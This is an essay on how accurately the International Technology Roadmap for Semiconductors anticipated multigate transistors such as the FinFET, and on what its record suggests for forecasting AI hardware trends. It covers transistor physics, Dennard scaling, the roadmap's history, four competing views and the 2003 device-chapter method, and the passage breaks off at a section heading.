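# How well semiconductor roadmaps foresaw multigate transistors, and what their record implies for forecasts of AI hardware

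## Transistors, multigate devices and the industry roadmap

A semiconductor roadmap is a published schedule of how small and fast transistors should become, at what voltage and by which year. The best known, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), came out from 1998 to 2015, and each edition looked about fifteen years ahead. Its schedule included multigate transistors, in which an electrode called the gate controls the current from two or more sides, rather than from one side as in the planar transistors the industry had built for decades. Intel began selling chips with multigate transistors in 2012, and the processors that train and run today's AI models depend on them. People who forecast AI extrapolate trends in those processors years ahead. The roadmap is a rare case in which experts published dates and figures for chip hardware early enough that anyone can now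 check them.

### How a planar transistor switches, and why a short one leaks

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch. It has two regions of silicon in the chip's surface, the source and the drain, separated by a strip called the channel. The gate lies over the channel, and a thin insulating layer called the gate oxide separates them. When the gate has no voltage on it, an energy barrier holds back the electrons in the source. Voltage on the gate lowers the barrier, and at the threshold voltage a significant current starts to flow between the source and the drain.

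That current charges or discharges the small capacitance of the wires and of the next transistors' gates. Loke, Stephany and colleagues (2012), in *2D to 3D MOS Technology Evolution for Circuit Designers*, give the time this takes as CV/I (capacitance times voltage, divided by current) and the power as CV²f, where f is the switching frequency. Reducing the physical gate length, the measured length of the gate along the channel, increases the current and lowers the capacitance, so the transistor switches faster. It also lets more transistors fit on the chip.

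No transistor turns off completely, though. Electrons in the source have a spread of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier. Below the threshold the current therefore falls exponentially with gate voltage and never drops straight to zero, as Taur explained in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling* (2002). Engineers describe the steepness of the fall by the subthreshold slope S, the change in gate voltage that changes the current tenfold:

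S = m × (kT/q) × ln 10

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of the electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts (mV) and ln 10 is about 2.3, which gives 60 mV per decade (a factor of ten in current). The factor m is the gate voltage needed to shift the barrier by one unit. It would be 1 for a perfect gate but is higher for a real one, because the silicon underneath also affects the channel. For planar transistors of the "28 nm" generation, Loke and colleagues gave a slope of 100 to 110 mV per decade. Shrinking the transistor does not change the 60 mV, because kT/q does not depend on the device's dimensions.

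By Taur's figures, each 0.1 volt reduction in threshold voltage increases leakage about tenfold. For a chip with 100 million transistors, he allowed each transistor tens of nanoamperes of leakage when off, which adds up to a few amperes when the chip is idle. To stay within that limit, the threshold had to be roughly 0.2 volts or more on a hot chip.

Short gates make matters worse, because the drain has an electric field too. In a long transistor this field dies out before it reaches the source end of the channel. By Taur's rule of thumb, the gate keeps control of the channel as long as the channel is at least twice as long as the combined depth of the oxide and the silicon under the gate's influence. In a shorter channel the drain begins to lower the barrier by itself, and the threshold drops. Engineers call these short-channel effects. In the "28 nm" planar transistors that Loke and colleagues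 described, one volt on the drain lowered the threshold by 150 to 160 mV. At a slope of about 105 mV per decade, that means roughly thirty times more leakage.

The standard remedies in a planar device were a thinner oxide and heavier doping, which adds foreign atoms to the silicon to confine the drain's field. Both had limits. Electrons tunnel through an oxide only a few atoms thick, and Taur put the minimum thickness at 1.0 to 1.5 nanometres. Heavy doping makes nominally identical transistors differ, because each contains a slightly different number of foreign atoms. Taur still expected planar transistors with a carefully shaped doping profile to reach a channel length of 20 nanometres.

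### Dennard scaling

For some thirty years, designers had a recipe for shrinking a transistor without overheating the chip. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) at IBM proposed it in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. They divided every length and voltage by the same factor κ and multiplied the doping by κ. Electric field is voltage over distance, so the fields inside the smaller transistor stay the same. They tested the rule with κ = 5, comparing devices with oxides 100 and 20 nanometres thick. After they rescaled voltage and current by five, the two sets of measured curves nearly matched.

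Historically, each generation of chips shrank lengths to about 0.7 times their previous value. In *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)*, Gargini put the pace at one generation every three years, and more recently every two. A factor of 0.7 corresponds to κ = 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The table shows the effect of one generation, first under the 1974 rule and then with the voltage held constant.

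| Quantity | Rule of 1974 | After a 0.7× shrink | Same shrink, voltage constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, width, oxide thickness | 1/κ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Capacitance | 1/κ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Delay | 1/κ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Transistors per unit of area | κ² | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1.00 | 2.04 |

The power figures follow from CV²f. With scaled voltage, each transistor's power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of its former value. Its area also falls to 0.49, so the heat per square millimetre does not change. The same area can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each 43% faster, without producing more heat. The constant-voltage column follows scaling rules that Dennard, Cai and Kumar derived on the assumption that speed would keep rising with the shrink (*A Perspective on Today's Scaling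 Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, 2006). Under these rules, the heat per square millimetre quadruples over two generations.

The voltage did stop falling, for a reason Dennard and colleagues had noted in their 1974 paper: the subthreshold slope does not scale unless the chip is cooled in proportion. A single 0.7 step would take the chip from room temperature to about 210 kelvin (minus 63 degrees Celsius), and the cold would also disrupt the scaling rule for current. Designers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold voltage. The supply voltage could not go much lower either, because a transistor slows badly once its threshold exceeds about 0.3 of the supply. Taur expected the supply to level off near one volt.

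*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) traced the supply voltage of microprocessors. It stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then fell in step with feature size down to the "130 nm" generation, and after that fell slowly if at all. The paper's data also show that practice never quite matched the scaling rule. Heat per unit of area had already risen thirtyfold while voltages were still falling, mainly because designers doubled clock frequency every generation, faster than the transistors alone would have allowed. Dennard, Cai and Kumar calculated that by the "90 nm" generation, cutting the supply and threshold voltages further would have raised total power for a given performance.

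Engineers had foreseen this. The forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* cites a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi with a subsection on the "nonscalability" of the threshold voltage. It was much harder to know whether anyone would find a way around the limit.

### Gates on several sides

A gate on more than one side of the channel cannot bring a transistor below 60 mV per decade, but it can bring it much closer to that figure and keep the drain's field out of the channel. In an interview for *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET* (Rhodes, 2011), Chenming Hu of the University of California, Berkeley, compared the channel to a bleeding vein, which is easier to stop by pinching from both sides than by pressing from one.

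In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin of silicon, and the gate covers two or three sides of it. Intel calls its three-sided version Tri-Gate. The fin is so thin that the gate's field clears it entirely of mobile charge when the transistor is off, a condition called full depletion. This leaves no silicon beyond the gate's control for current to leak through. The fin also needs little or no doping, which removes one source of variation, although its height and width must now be uniform. According to Real World Tech's *Intel's 22nm Tri-Gate Transistors*, Intel reported that the new transistors were 18% faster than its previous planar ones at 1 volt and 37% faster at 0.7 volts. The gain was larger at the lower voltage, as expected from a steeper subthreshold slope.

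Current also depends on how wide the channel is. In a Tri-Gate transistor it flows along both sides of the fin and along the top, so

effective width = 2 × fin height + fin width.

Intel's first generation of fins was 34 nanometres high and 8 wide, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Full-scale use of FinFETs has started*. The two sides and top of each fin together give 2 × 34 + 8 = 76 nanometres of channel width on a strip of silicon 8 nanometres across. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring fins need space between them. Real World Tech cites a finding by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that FinFETs provide nearly twice the channel width of a planar transistor in the same area. Intel's next two generations had taller fins, at 42 and 46 nanometres, which increased the effective width to 92 and 99 nanometres.

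The width of a FinFET can only be increased in steps. A designer who needs more current puts several fins side by side under one gate, and can have a width of 76 or 152 nanometres but nothing in between. Comparisons of FinFETs also depend on how width is defined. *Sub 50-nm FinFET* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 1999) gives the current of one device as 410 or 820 microamperes per micrometre, depending on the definition. Fins are also hard to make, because they must be narrower than the gate is long, which makes them harder to pattern than the gate itself. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan puts the necessary fin width at a third to a half of the gate length, while Huang and colleagues found that 70% was still good enough.

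Fully depleted SOI (silicon on insulator) was a rival to the FinFET that kept the transistor flat. It puts a single gate on a very thin layer of silicon above an insulating layer, so it too leaves no deep silicon for current to leak through. Chang, Choi and colleagues studied both designs at Berkeley in *Extremely Scaled FinFETs and Ultra-Thin Body SOI CMOS Devices*, and found that a thin film of silicon controlled short-channel effects in both, down to gates of around 10 nanometres. Real World Tech reported that Intel estimated fully depleted SOI would add 10% to the cost of a finished wafer and Tri-Gate 2 to 3%, though Intel gave those figures to explain a choice it had already made.

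In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. The channel is usually split into several flat ribbons of silicon, called nanosheets, stacked one above another, with the gate wrapped around each. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* calls this the most advanced transistor in mass production today. Imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, expects it to last several generations, until manufacturers start stacking whole transistors in pairs in the early 2030s.

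All of these shapes are older than the products. In 1984 Sekigawa and Hayashi, of Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory, published calculations for a transistor with an additional gate underneath. The IEEE, the international society of electrical engineers, credits Hitachi's Central Research Laboratory with first demonstrating the fin in 1989. *A fully depleted lean-channel transistor (DELTA)* (Hisamoto, Kaga and colleagues, 1990) described the device, which had a gate over an upright, ultrathin piece of silicon on insulator.

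Digh Hisamoto then worked with a Berkeley team led by Hu, Jeffrey Bokor and Tsu-Jae King. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the project, which began in 1997 and aimed to make a transistor smaller than 25 nanometres, a tenth of the size then in production. In *A folded-channel MOSFET for deep-sub-tenth micron era* (1998), Hisamoto, Lee and colleagues reported gates as short as 20 nanometres. A year later the team was using the name FinFET and had made an 18-nanometre device of the opposite polarity, since logic circuits need both kinds. Huang and colleagues also simulated a working version at 10 nanometres.

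Rhodes writes that the Berkeley researchers estimated in 2000 that volume production was about ten years away. Intel announced its Tri-Gate process in May 2011. The estimate looks excellent, but the source is the university's own article, written three weeks after Intel's announcement, which is weaker evidence than a forecast table published at the time.

### Who wrote the roadmaps

The industry's roadmaps supplied dated tables. SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chipmakers, drew up the first ones in 1987, according to *International Technology Roadmaps* by Spencer and Seidel, who both worked there. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, took on a broader version under Gordon Moore, then chairman of Intel. About 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas. Eleven working groups, each covering a field such as lithography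 or packaging, had circulated drafts beforehand, and the sessions continued until the participants agreed. Their tables ran to 2007. Almost 300 people took part in the 1994 edition, which extended the tables to 2010, assuming that chip complexity would keep quadrupling every three years. A third national roadmap followed in 1997.

By then the industry was global. In April 1998 the American association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. Gargini recounts that the five associations first revised the 1997 tables, as the ITRS 1998 Update, and then wrote a full edition in 1999. Full editions appeared in odd years and partial revisions in even years until 2013, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* (2022). The chapter on transistors, called the "device chapter" here, was titled "Process Integration, Devices, and Structures".

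The contributor lists in the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003) include the FinFET inventors Hisamoto, King and Hu. Hisamoto and King belonged to the working group for the device chapter, and Hu sat on the international committee as a member for Taiwan. The roadmap's early inclusion of multigate transistors therefore shows little foresight, and the accuracy of its dates and numbers is a harder test.

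In December 2012 the committee decided to reorganise the work around whole systems, such as phones and data centres, and less around the transistor. The result, ITRS 2.0, came out as the 2015 edition, with projections to 2030. *SIA Releases Final Semiconductor Roadmap*, in Circuits Assembly, reported that the American association had announced it as the last edition. The IEEE took over with a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). The IEEE's *What is the IRDS?* dates its start to May 2016 and its first edition to 2017. The IRDS keeps the fifteen-year horizon, and the IEEE now lists editions up to a 2025 update.

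### Node names, FLOP/s and price-performance

Node names can mislead anyone who checks these documents against real chips. Chipmakers label each generation of their process with a node name, such as "22 nm" or "N2". These names look like measurements, and they once came close to being measurements. In the 2003 ITRS, "hp90" stood for a half-pitch of 90 nanometres, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a memory chip.

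Even then the name did not match the length of the gate. Dennard, Cai and Kumar put the gates of the "90 nm" generation at 50 to 70 nanometres and those of an early "65 nm" process at 35. Later the names kept shrinking while the dimensions shrank more slowly. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10nm silicon won't arrive until 2039* gives 23 nanometres as the distance between gates in TSMC's "3 nm" chips, although the figure fits the spacing of the finest wires better. Imec's plan for 2038, which Tom's Hardware covered in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, has a node name smaller than the repeating unit of a silicon crystal, about 0.54 nanometres. Early work on the IRDS projected that the channel would stop shrinking well above that, at around 12 nanometres, as Design & Reuse reported in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. A projection of 10-nanometre gates therefore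 has to be checked against measured gates, not against chips labelled "10 nm".

Forecasts of AI use different units. FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is the number of additions and multiplications a chip can do each second on numbers with a fractional part. Price-performance is the computing speed a dollar of hardware buys, usually in FLOP/s per dollar. Both depend on the transistors, how designers arrange them and how many bits they use for each number. Price-performance also depends on what the seller charges. A forecaster can therefore be right about gate length and wrong about FLOP/s per dollar, or the reverse.

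## Four views of what the roadmap's record shows

Few people have asked how well the ITRS foresaw the multigate transistor and what that means for forecasts of AI hardware, though many have argued about parts of the question. The roadmap's chairman has defended its record, an engineer has criticised its numbers, sociologists and historians have asked why chips improved on schedule, and others have pointed out that computing kept getting cheaper whatever device it used. Each of the four views below combines such remarks. These people were mostly writing about chips in general, so the implications for AI hardware are inferences from their arguments.

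### Gargini: experts can see a decade ahead

The best-known claim about the roadmap's foresight is in the foreword to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), according to which the roadmap "clearly articulated" three changes to the planar transistor in 1998 and all three reached production. Strained silicon, a crystal stretched or squeezed so that charge moves through it faster, came in 2003. In 2007 chipmakers replaced the gate oxide with a "high-κ" insulator, which can be thicker and so leaks less, and put a metal gate on top. The FinFET followed in 2011. Paolo Gargini chaired the ITRS while he was Intel's director of technology strategy, and later chaired its successor, the IRDS. In *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023), he went further and wrote that these devices entered manufacturing "as outlined and scheduled by the ITRS".

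He argues that universities usually work on a solution ten years or more before the industry needs it, and that companies overlook it because they plan only three to five years ahead. A committee can therefore find the next transistor by reading older papers. *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) reports a talk in which Gargini allowed about fifteen years from idea to product, with ten for laboratory research and the rest for manufacturers and equipment suppliers to make the device in volume. Money pays for more people and machines, but "you can't buy more time". The whole industry must also agree on one solution, because equipment, materials and designs all depend on it.

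This reasoning can also produce forecasts. McLellan recalls a conference course from about 2015 where academics spent the morning presenting carbon nanotubes and other exotic devices. Engineers, probably from IBM, replied that new ideas take ten years to reach volume production, so transistors in the coming "5 nm" generation would closely resemble FinFETs, and even gate-all-around might come too late. Chipmakers shipped that generation in 2020 using FinFETs.

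Gargini tells a similar story about the gate oxide. In 1971 Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology calculated that electrons would leak through the oxide too freely once it thinned to about 5 nanometres. Gordon Moore believed the prediction, and by 1991 he was asking what the industry planned to do about it.

The claim about 1998 is weaker than it looks. The organisation that wrote the roadmap made it more than twenty years later, and gave the years in which the devices arrived but no dates forecast for them in 1998. Accounts also differ on what Gargini and his colleagues foresaw. McLellan writes that Gargini predicted in 1998 that the transistor would end up with a metal gate all around its channel, though nobody then knew how to build one. McLellan counts the FinFET, with its gate on three sides, as three-quarters of the way there. The foreword also leaves out a fourth part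 of the 1998 programme, other semiconductor materials such as germanium, which IEEE lists elsewhere in the 2020 edition. Frazzoli (2020), in *Semiconductor industry now "barely in the 18 nm generation" according to IEEE*, made a stronger claim, that the ITRS had "predicted" the changes in 1998 and had a record of doing so reliably.

A fair count would include the candidates that have not arrived. In the 2017 talk, Gargini also had hopes for tunnel transistors, negative-capacitance transistors and carbon nanotubes, and expected nanotubes to win in the long run if anyone could manufacture them.

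If Gargini is right, AI forecasters can rely on today's device roadmaps for about a decade. The transistors in the AI chips of the mid-2030s should already exist in laboratories, and a radically better device that nobody has yet built should not affect forecasts for the years before then. The rule assumes that laboratories keep working at their past pace, so it would fail if AI sped up device research. It also covers only the kind of transistor and doesn't provide the numbers needed to forecast FLOP/s.

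### Hoefflinger: the numbers deserve a discount

Bernd Hoefflinger, who directed the Institute for Microelectronics in Stuttgart, criticised those numbers in a series of books that began with *Chips 2020*. In that book's chapter *ITRS*, Hoefflinger (2011) called the roadmap a "quantitative strategy", something no other industry had attempted. He singled out a target for gates 5.6 nanometres long with a tolerance of 1 nanometre as a sign of how aggressive the strategy was. The tolerance was a "3 sigma" figure, so about 99.7% of gates would have to fall within it. One nanometre is 18% of the gate's length but only about two repeating units of the silicon crystal.

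Doping was another problem. A cube of silicon 10 nanometres on a side has a volume of 10⁻¹⁸ cubic centimetres, so at a typical doping of 10¹⁸ foreign atoms per cubic centimetre it contains one such atom on average. When the average is N, the number of atoms varies randomly by about √N, which is 10% for a channel with an average of 100 foreign atoms and 100% for a channel with an average of one. A chip with billions of transistors cannot work if they differ that much. The argument is weaker for multigate transistors, which need little or no doping.

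By July 2015, Hoefflinger had written in *CHIPS 2020 VOL. 2* that the "nanometer road map" had reached its limit at about 14 nanometres. He also observed there that projections more than five years ahead had repeatedly needed cutting. Hoefflinger's *IRDS* (2020), a chapter in a third book, states that the nanometre roadmap ended in 2016, as he had predicted in 2012.

Some people inside the roadmap organisation shared part of this criticism. HPCwire quotes Tom Conte, later vice-chair of the IRDS, as saying that since 2005 the industry had been getting more transistors but "they're really not all that much better". Even Mead's calculation, which Gargini cites as foresight, fits this view. Mead identified the right problem, but chipmakers went well below 5 nanometres.

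Hoefflinger's own forecasts have a mixed record too. Chipmakers went past his "14 nm", whether he meant a node name or a real dimension. Node names went on to "10 nm", "7 nm" and "5 nm". IEEE put the half-pitch of the finest wires at 18 nanometres in 2020, and Gargini put the most advanced processes at around 12 nanometres in 2023. The ITRS itself did end on time. eeNews Europe's *Book review nanochips 2030 charts key chip technologies* credits the books with foreseeing the slowing of Moore's law and the rise of neural networks in hardware, but notes that the internet outages predicted in the second book mostly did not happen.

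Someone who holds this view would accept the roadmap's list of devices but discount its figures, more heavily the further ahead they lie. For AI hardware, they would treat a published projection of density or speed for 2035 as probably too high. Hoefflinger's criticism does not extend to discounting FLOP/s, however. He objected to measuring progress in nanometres, but thought exponential growth could continue through better energy efficiency and chips that do more with each transistor.

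### The industry made its forecasts come true

A forecast can succeed because people work to fulfil it. Disco and van der Meulen (2009) make this case for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. They argue that chipmaking techniques alone cannot explain the law's accuracy. Companies, scientists and governments judge their own and one another's achievements against the predicted values, and work to reach them.

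In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives a reason why companies would behave this way. He accepts that technologies show persistent patterns but objects to calling the patterns "natural". He draws on the economists Herbert Simon, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who doubted that companies can maximise profit. Finding the most profitable choice requires information, which costs money, and a company cannot know beforehand how much is worth buying. Managers therefore follow rules of thumb and review them only when results become unsatisfactory. They rely on these rules most when a technology is new and its future costs are unknown. A doubling every two years would serve as one such rule, and a published roadmap lets each supplier know what the others are aiming for.

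MacKenzie described economics as "an engine, not a camera", and IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* applies the phrase to chips. Moore came to a similar opinion, saying that his law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

Gargini supplies some of the best evidence for this view, although he uses it to praise the roadmap. In July 1998 researchers from the ITRS regions met in San Francisco and, by IEEE's account, launched a worldwide programme to rebuild the transistor. Major changes had been arriving roughly 25 years apart, and the programme's goal was to cut that gap by more than half. The US government allocated over $400 million to nanotechnology research in 2001, other governments followed, and the world total soon approached $1 billion. When SEMATECH, the American consortium, declined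 to build prototypes, Gargini and his colleagues turned to imec in Belgium. They also persuaded SEMATECH to pay imec $12 million for a three-year contract to demonstrate the high-κ gate. The ITRS (2001) credits the earlier national roadmaps with giving researchers "clear targets". If the same people named the FinFET, sought money for it and found a laboratory to develop it, its arrival in 2011 is weak evidence of their skill as forecasters.

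Competition can also hold an industry to a schedule, without any common plan. Mollick (2006) describes how this happened in memory chips around 1980, a decade before the first national roadmap. American companies tried to get ahead by using techniques meant for the following generation in their 64-kilobit chips, and ran into delays. Japanese companies upgraded their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Production costs fell quickly with volume, so the late companies had to match low prices while their own costs were still high. In earlier years a few delayed American companies could have held up the whole generation. Once there were rivals abroad, a company lost money if it moved more slowly than the rest of the industry, or if it tried to move much faster and failed.

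Government support helped here too. The Japanese state had paid about $250 million, 40% of the cost, for a joint research programme that prepared its companies for this contest. Still, Mollick's account weakens the idea that steady progress needs a roadmap with dates. Designers of AI chips compete with one another even though they have no joint roadmap for FLOP/s per dollar.

By the time of the last ITRS, the coordination had weakened even in chipmaking. Semiconductor Digest describes an industry in which the few remaining leaders each had a secret internal roadmap and little reason to share it. On this view, the ITRS's partial success should not make a forecaster more confident in AI hardware trends, because the conditions behind that success have largely gone and never applied to price-performance.

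King and Mertens, who write on the ethics of prediction, point out that self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals", because the prediction comes true and nobody learns whether it was well founded. The roadmap's failures, however, do provide a strong error signal. When a whole industry aims at a figure and misses, physics or cost must have held it back despite everyone's efforts, and either can also hold back a trend that nobody coordinates.

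### Computing trends outlast devices

One can accept all this and still think that a record about transistors matters little, because extrapolating a long-run trend in the cost of computing does not require knowing which transistor comes next. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and the economist William Nordhaus each traced that cost back through vacuum tubes and relays to mechanical calculators, and found long runs of growth in computing power per dollar that outlasted any single kind of device. The research organisation Epoch AI follows similar trends in AI chips.

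The technology writer Kevin Kelly gives an example from spaceflight on his blog, The Technium. In the 1950s even enthusiasts expected no Moon landing before about 2000, but a trend curve pointed to a much earlier date. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, when the curve predicted, and the Moon landing followed twelve years later. Kelly asks how the curve could have accounted for secret Soviet work and dozens of separate teams, and whether it was a self-fulfilling prophecy or revealed something deeper. After the last Apollo crew left the Moon in 1972, however, nobody landed there again for at least fifty years.

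Chips offer closer evidence. In the talk McLellan reports, Gargini observed that the industry had moved from bipolar transistors through three successive kinds of MOS transistor (the type with an insulated gate) without slowing down. The heat limit of the mid-2000s was a harder test. Clock speeds stalled at a few gigahertz, so designers put several processor cores on each chip, which by IEEE's account improved performance much more slowly than before. IEEE wrote that graphics processors (GPUs) and other accelerators, which are built for particular tasks and run thousands of operations in parallel, then allowed performance to resume and even exceed its historical trend. In 2023 Gargini wrote in one place that performance had come closer to historical rates, and in another that it was progressing at the historical trend again. IEEE and Gargini both relied on a chart from Nvidia, which sells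 accelerators.

Parallel hardware speeds up only the work that a program can divide. If a share s of the work must run in sequence, then even an unlimited number of processors cannot speed up the whole by more than

maximum speed-up = 1/s.

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits how much extra processors can speed it up. McLellan gives the example of a program where that part is 5%, which can run at most 20 times faster. IEEE also warned that some problems cannot use parallel machines at all. Training and running neural networks is unusually easy to split among processors, so AI chips have followed the trend more easily than computers in general.

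Mollick raises a more serious objection. He argues that Moore's law looks like one continuous line because people kept revising it. In 1965 Moore expected the number of components to double every year. In 1975 he changed this to about every two years, starting around 1980, because he expected a new kind of memory chip to use up the remaining gains from clever layout. Natural background radiation disturbed those chips, the product failed, and growth slowed almost at once. Moore's chart also had no points between 1965 and 1968, because he had left out chips that fell short of what was possible at the time. His business partner Robert Noyce republished the chart for a wide audience in 1977 without explaining this, so readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth. Later writers switched from components per chip to memory density or processor speed, and changing the measure in this way can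 make a trend appear to continue.

Mollick did find that density doubled steadily, about every 26 months, across the 43 memory chips he plotted from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Aggregate trends can therefore hold for as long as two decades, and a forecaster who takes this view would extrapolate FLOP/s or price-performance directly. A slowdown in the FLOP/s data would change that forecast, but an error in the ITRS's gate lengths would hardly affect it.

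### The facts in dispute

Gargini was justified in using the word "scheduled" if ITRS editions from around 2000 put multigate transistors in production near 2011 and later editions kept that date. If the date kept moving, the committee foresaw the device but not when it would arrive.

The size and direction of the numerical errors matter for Hoefflinger's view. If nearly all of them were too optimistic, forecasters have a reason to lower their estimates, but if they fell on both sides, forecasters have a reason only to widen their ranges. The effect of an error also depends on how fast the quantity grows. If it doubles every T years, a forecast that is too high by a factor of f is T × log₂ f years early. With a doubling time of two years, a factor of two makes the forecast two years early, and a factor of eight makes it six years early.

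The argument from coordination requires that companies followed the published schedule, and there is some evidence against this. Gargini writes that Intel decided in 1989, three years before the Semiconductor Industry Association's first roadmap, to speed up its products and technology, and that it eventually introduced a new process every two years. If leading companies regularly departed from the published dates, the roadmap influenced them less than both its admirers and its sociological critics suppose.

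Those who trust aggregate trends need to know where the gains in AI chips came from. If most came from smaller transistors, price-performance will suffer when shrinking slows, even if the trend continued through many earlier changes of device. If most came from chip design and from using fewer bits per number, the transistor's record matters less. Those sources can run out too. For example, going from 32 bits to 4 takes only three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit.

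## Whether the roadmap was a forecast or a target

The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) presents the roadmap as both a forecast and a target. Its foreword says the roadmap "predicts the main trends" in the industry over 15 years, but its introduction says it was compiled "in the spirit of a challenge", by asking what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law. In *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), Andrew Kahng, who had chaired that edition's working group on chip design, listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in the work. He also compared the ITRS to a car whose drivers looked mostly in the rear-view mirror, with Moore's law as their destination.

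They had inherited that endpoint from the American roadmaps. By Spencer and Seidel's account, many experts doubted the rate of growth that the 1994 edition assumed, but it stayed because nobody could get agreement on a slower one. By 2001 the central committee was also deliberately pushing the numbers upwards. It issued the overall tables first, and each working group built its own tables on them. The committee called this a "top-down business incentive", meant to offset the groups' tendency to become conservative about the future, a caution most forecasters would want to keep.

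### From a speed target to a table

The ITRS's device chapter, *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures* (2003), describes its procedure, which used a spreadsheet of simplified transistor equations. The inputs included gate length, supply voltage and oxide thickness, and the outputs included leakage and drive current, which is the current when the transistor is fully on.

The authors then set a target for one output, intrinsic speed. For high-performance chips, such as server processors, they chose an average increase of 17% a year, which they gave as the historical rate. They picked trial values for the inputs, using scaling rules, device physics and engineering judgement, and adjusted them until the spreadsheet met the target. The values that worked went into the published table. They also tried to change each input smoothly from year to year and to put off major innovations, such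 as high-κ insulators and new transistor shapes, for as long as possible.

For phone and laptop chips, the authors fixed the leakage instead. In 2003, a transistor for a basic phone could leak up to 10 picoamperes per micrometre of width, three thousand times less than one for a server. The authors did not choose all the gate lengths either, because the high-performance values came from the central tables.

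Under Dennard's rule, delay falls to 0.7 times its previous value in each generation, so a 17% annual increase in speed corresponds to a new generation about every 2.3 years. The central tables projected that gates would shrink more slowly than this in the long run. Between 2010 and 2018, the projected gate length fell from 18 to 7 nanometres, a factor of 2.6, while the target required speed to rise by a factor of 3.5. Other improvements had to make up the difference, and some rows simply list the calculated amount needed. The row for strained silicon, for example, gives a "required" improvement factor that rises from 1.0 in 2003 to 2.0 in 2007.

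The speed calculation itself is short. These are the 2003 chapter's values for a high-performance transistor, per micrometre of width:

| Quantity | 2003 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical gate length | 45 nm | 18 nm |
| Capacitance C | 0.98 femtofarads | 0.745 femtofarads |
| Supply voltage V | 1.2 volts | 1.0 volts |
| Drive current I | 0.98 milliamperes | 1.90 milliamperes |
| Delay CV/I | 1.20 picoseconds | 0.39 picoseconds |

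Multiplying capacitance by voltage and dividing by current gives a delay of 0.98 × 1.2 / 0.98 = 1.20 picoseconds for 2003 and 0.745 × 1.0 / 1.90 = 0.39 picoseconds for 2010. Speed therefore rises by a factor of 3.06, just above the target of 17% a year for seven years (1.17⁷ = 3.00). Lower capacitance and voltage contribute a factor of 1.58, and the current has to nearly double to provide the rest.

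The spreadsheet represented the multigate transistor mainly as a factor that multiplied the subthreshold slope. The factor was 1.0 for a planar transistor, 0.7 to 0.8 for fully depleted SOI and 0.5 to 0.6 for multigate. These values were described as rough estimates.

A simplified calculation shows how such a factor produces a date. Suppose the 2010 transistor is multigate, with a factor of 0.6 and a slope of 75 mV per decade. A planar transistor of the same size would then have a slope of 125 mV per decade. The table puts the threshold at 0.15 volts. Between the threshold and zero gate voltage, the multigate transistor's current falls by a factor of 10^2 (150/75 = 2) and the planar one's by only 10^1.2 (150/125 = 1.2), so the planar transistor leaks about six times as much. To match the multigate transistor's leakage, a designer has to raise the planar transistor's threshold to 0.25 volts.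 If drive current is proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold, it drops from 0.85 to 0.75 units, or by 12%. The planar transistor is then only 2.70 times as fast as in 2003, short of the target of 3.00.

Each date the chapter gave for multigate transistors was therefore the year when simpler transistors could no longer meet the model's speed target. In the 2003 chapter, fully depleted SOI filled a two-year gap before the switch to multigate.

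The date also depended on other limits. In the same example, a company could keep the planar transistor and the lower threshold if it accepted six times the leakage. It could also raise the supply to 1.5 volts, which would be just enough to restore the target speed but would use 2.25 times as much energy each time a transistor switched.

The ITRS chapter warned that other sets of inputs could meet the same target, and predicted that companies would take considerably different paths. Successive editions also differed a great deal. The table below compares the 2001 edition's projections for high-performance transistors in 2007, as given in Kahng's slides, with those of the 2003 edition.

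| Projection for 2007 | 2001 edition | 2003 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Physical gate length | 25 nm | 25 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 volts | 1.1 volts |
| Threshold voltage | 0.05 volts | 0.18 volts |
| Drive current per micrometre | 1.09 milliamperes | 1.51 milliamperes |
| Leakage per micrometre | 1.00 microamperes | 0.07 microamperes |
| Delay | 0.66 picoseconds | 0.64 picoseconds |

Gate length and delay are almost the same in the 2001 and 2003 editions because those two values were fixed in advance. The 2003 transistor leaks a fourteenth as much as the 2001 one but needs about twice the energy to switch. In 2007, the roadmap listed a leakage of 0.34 microamperes, again for a 25-nanometre gate. Agreement between editions on speed therefore doesn't show how well anyone could foresee the transistor that would deliver it.

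### Parallel paths from 2007

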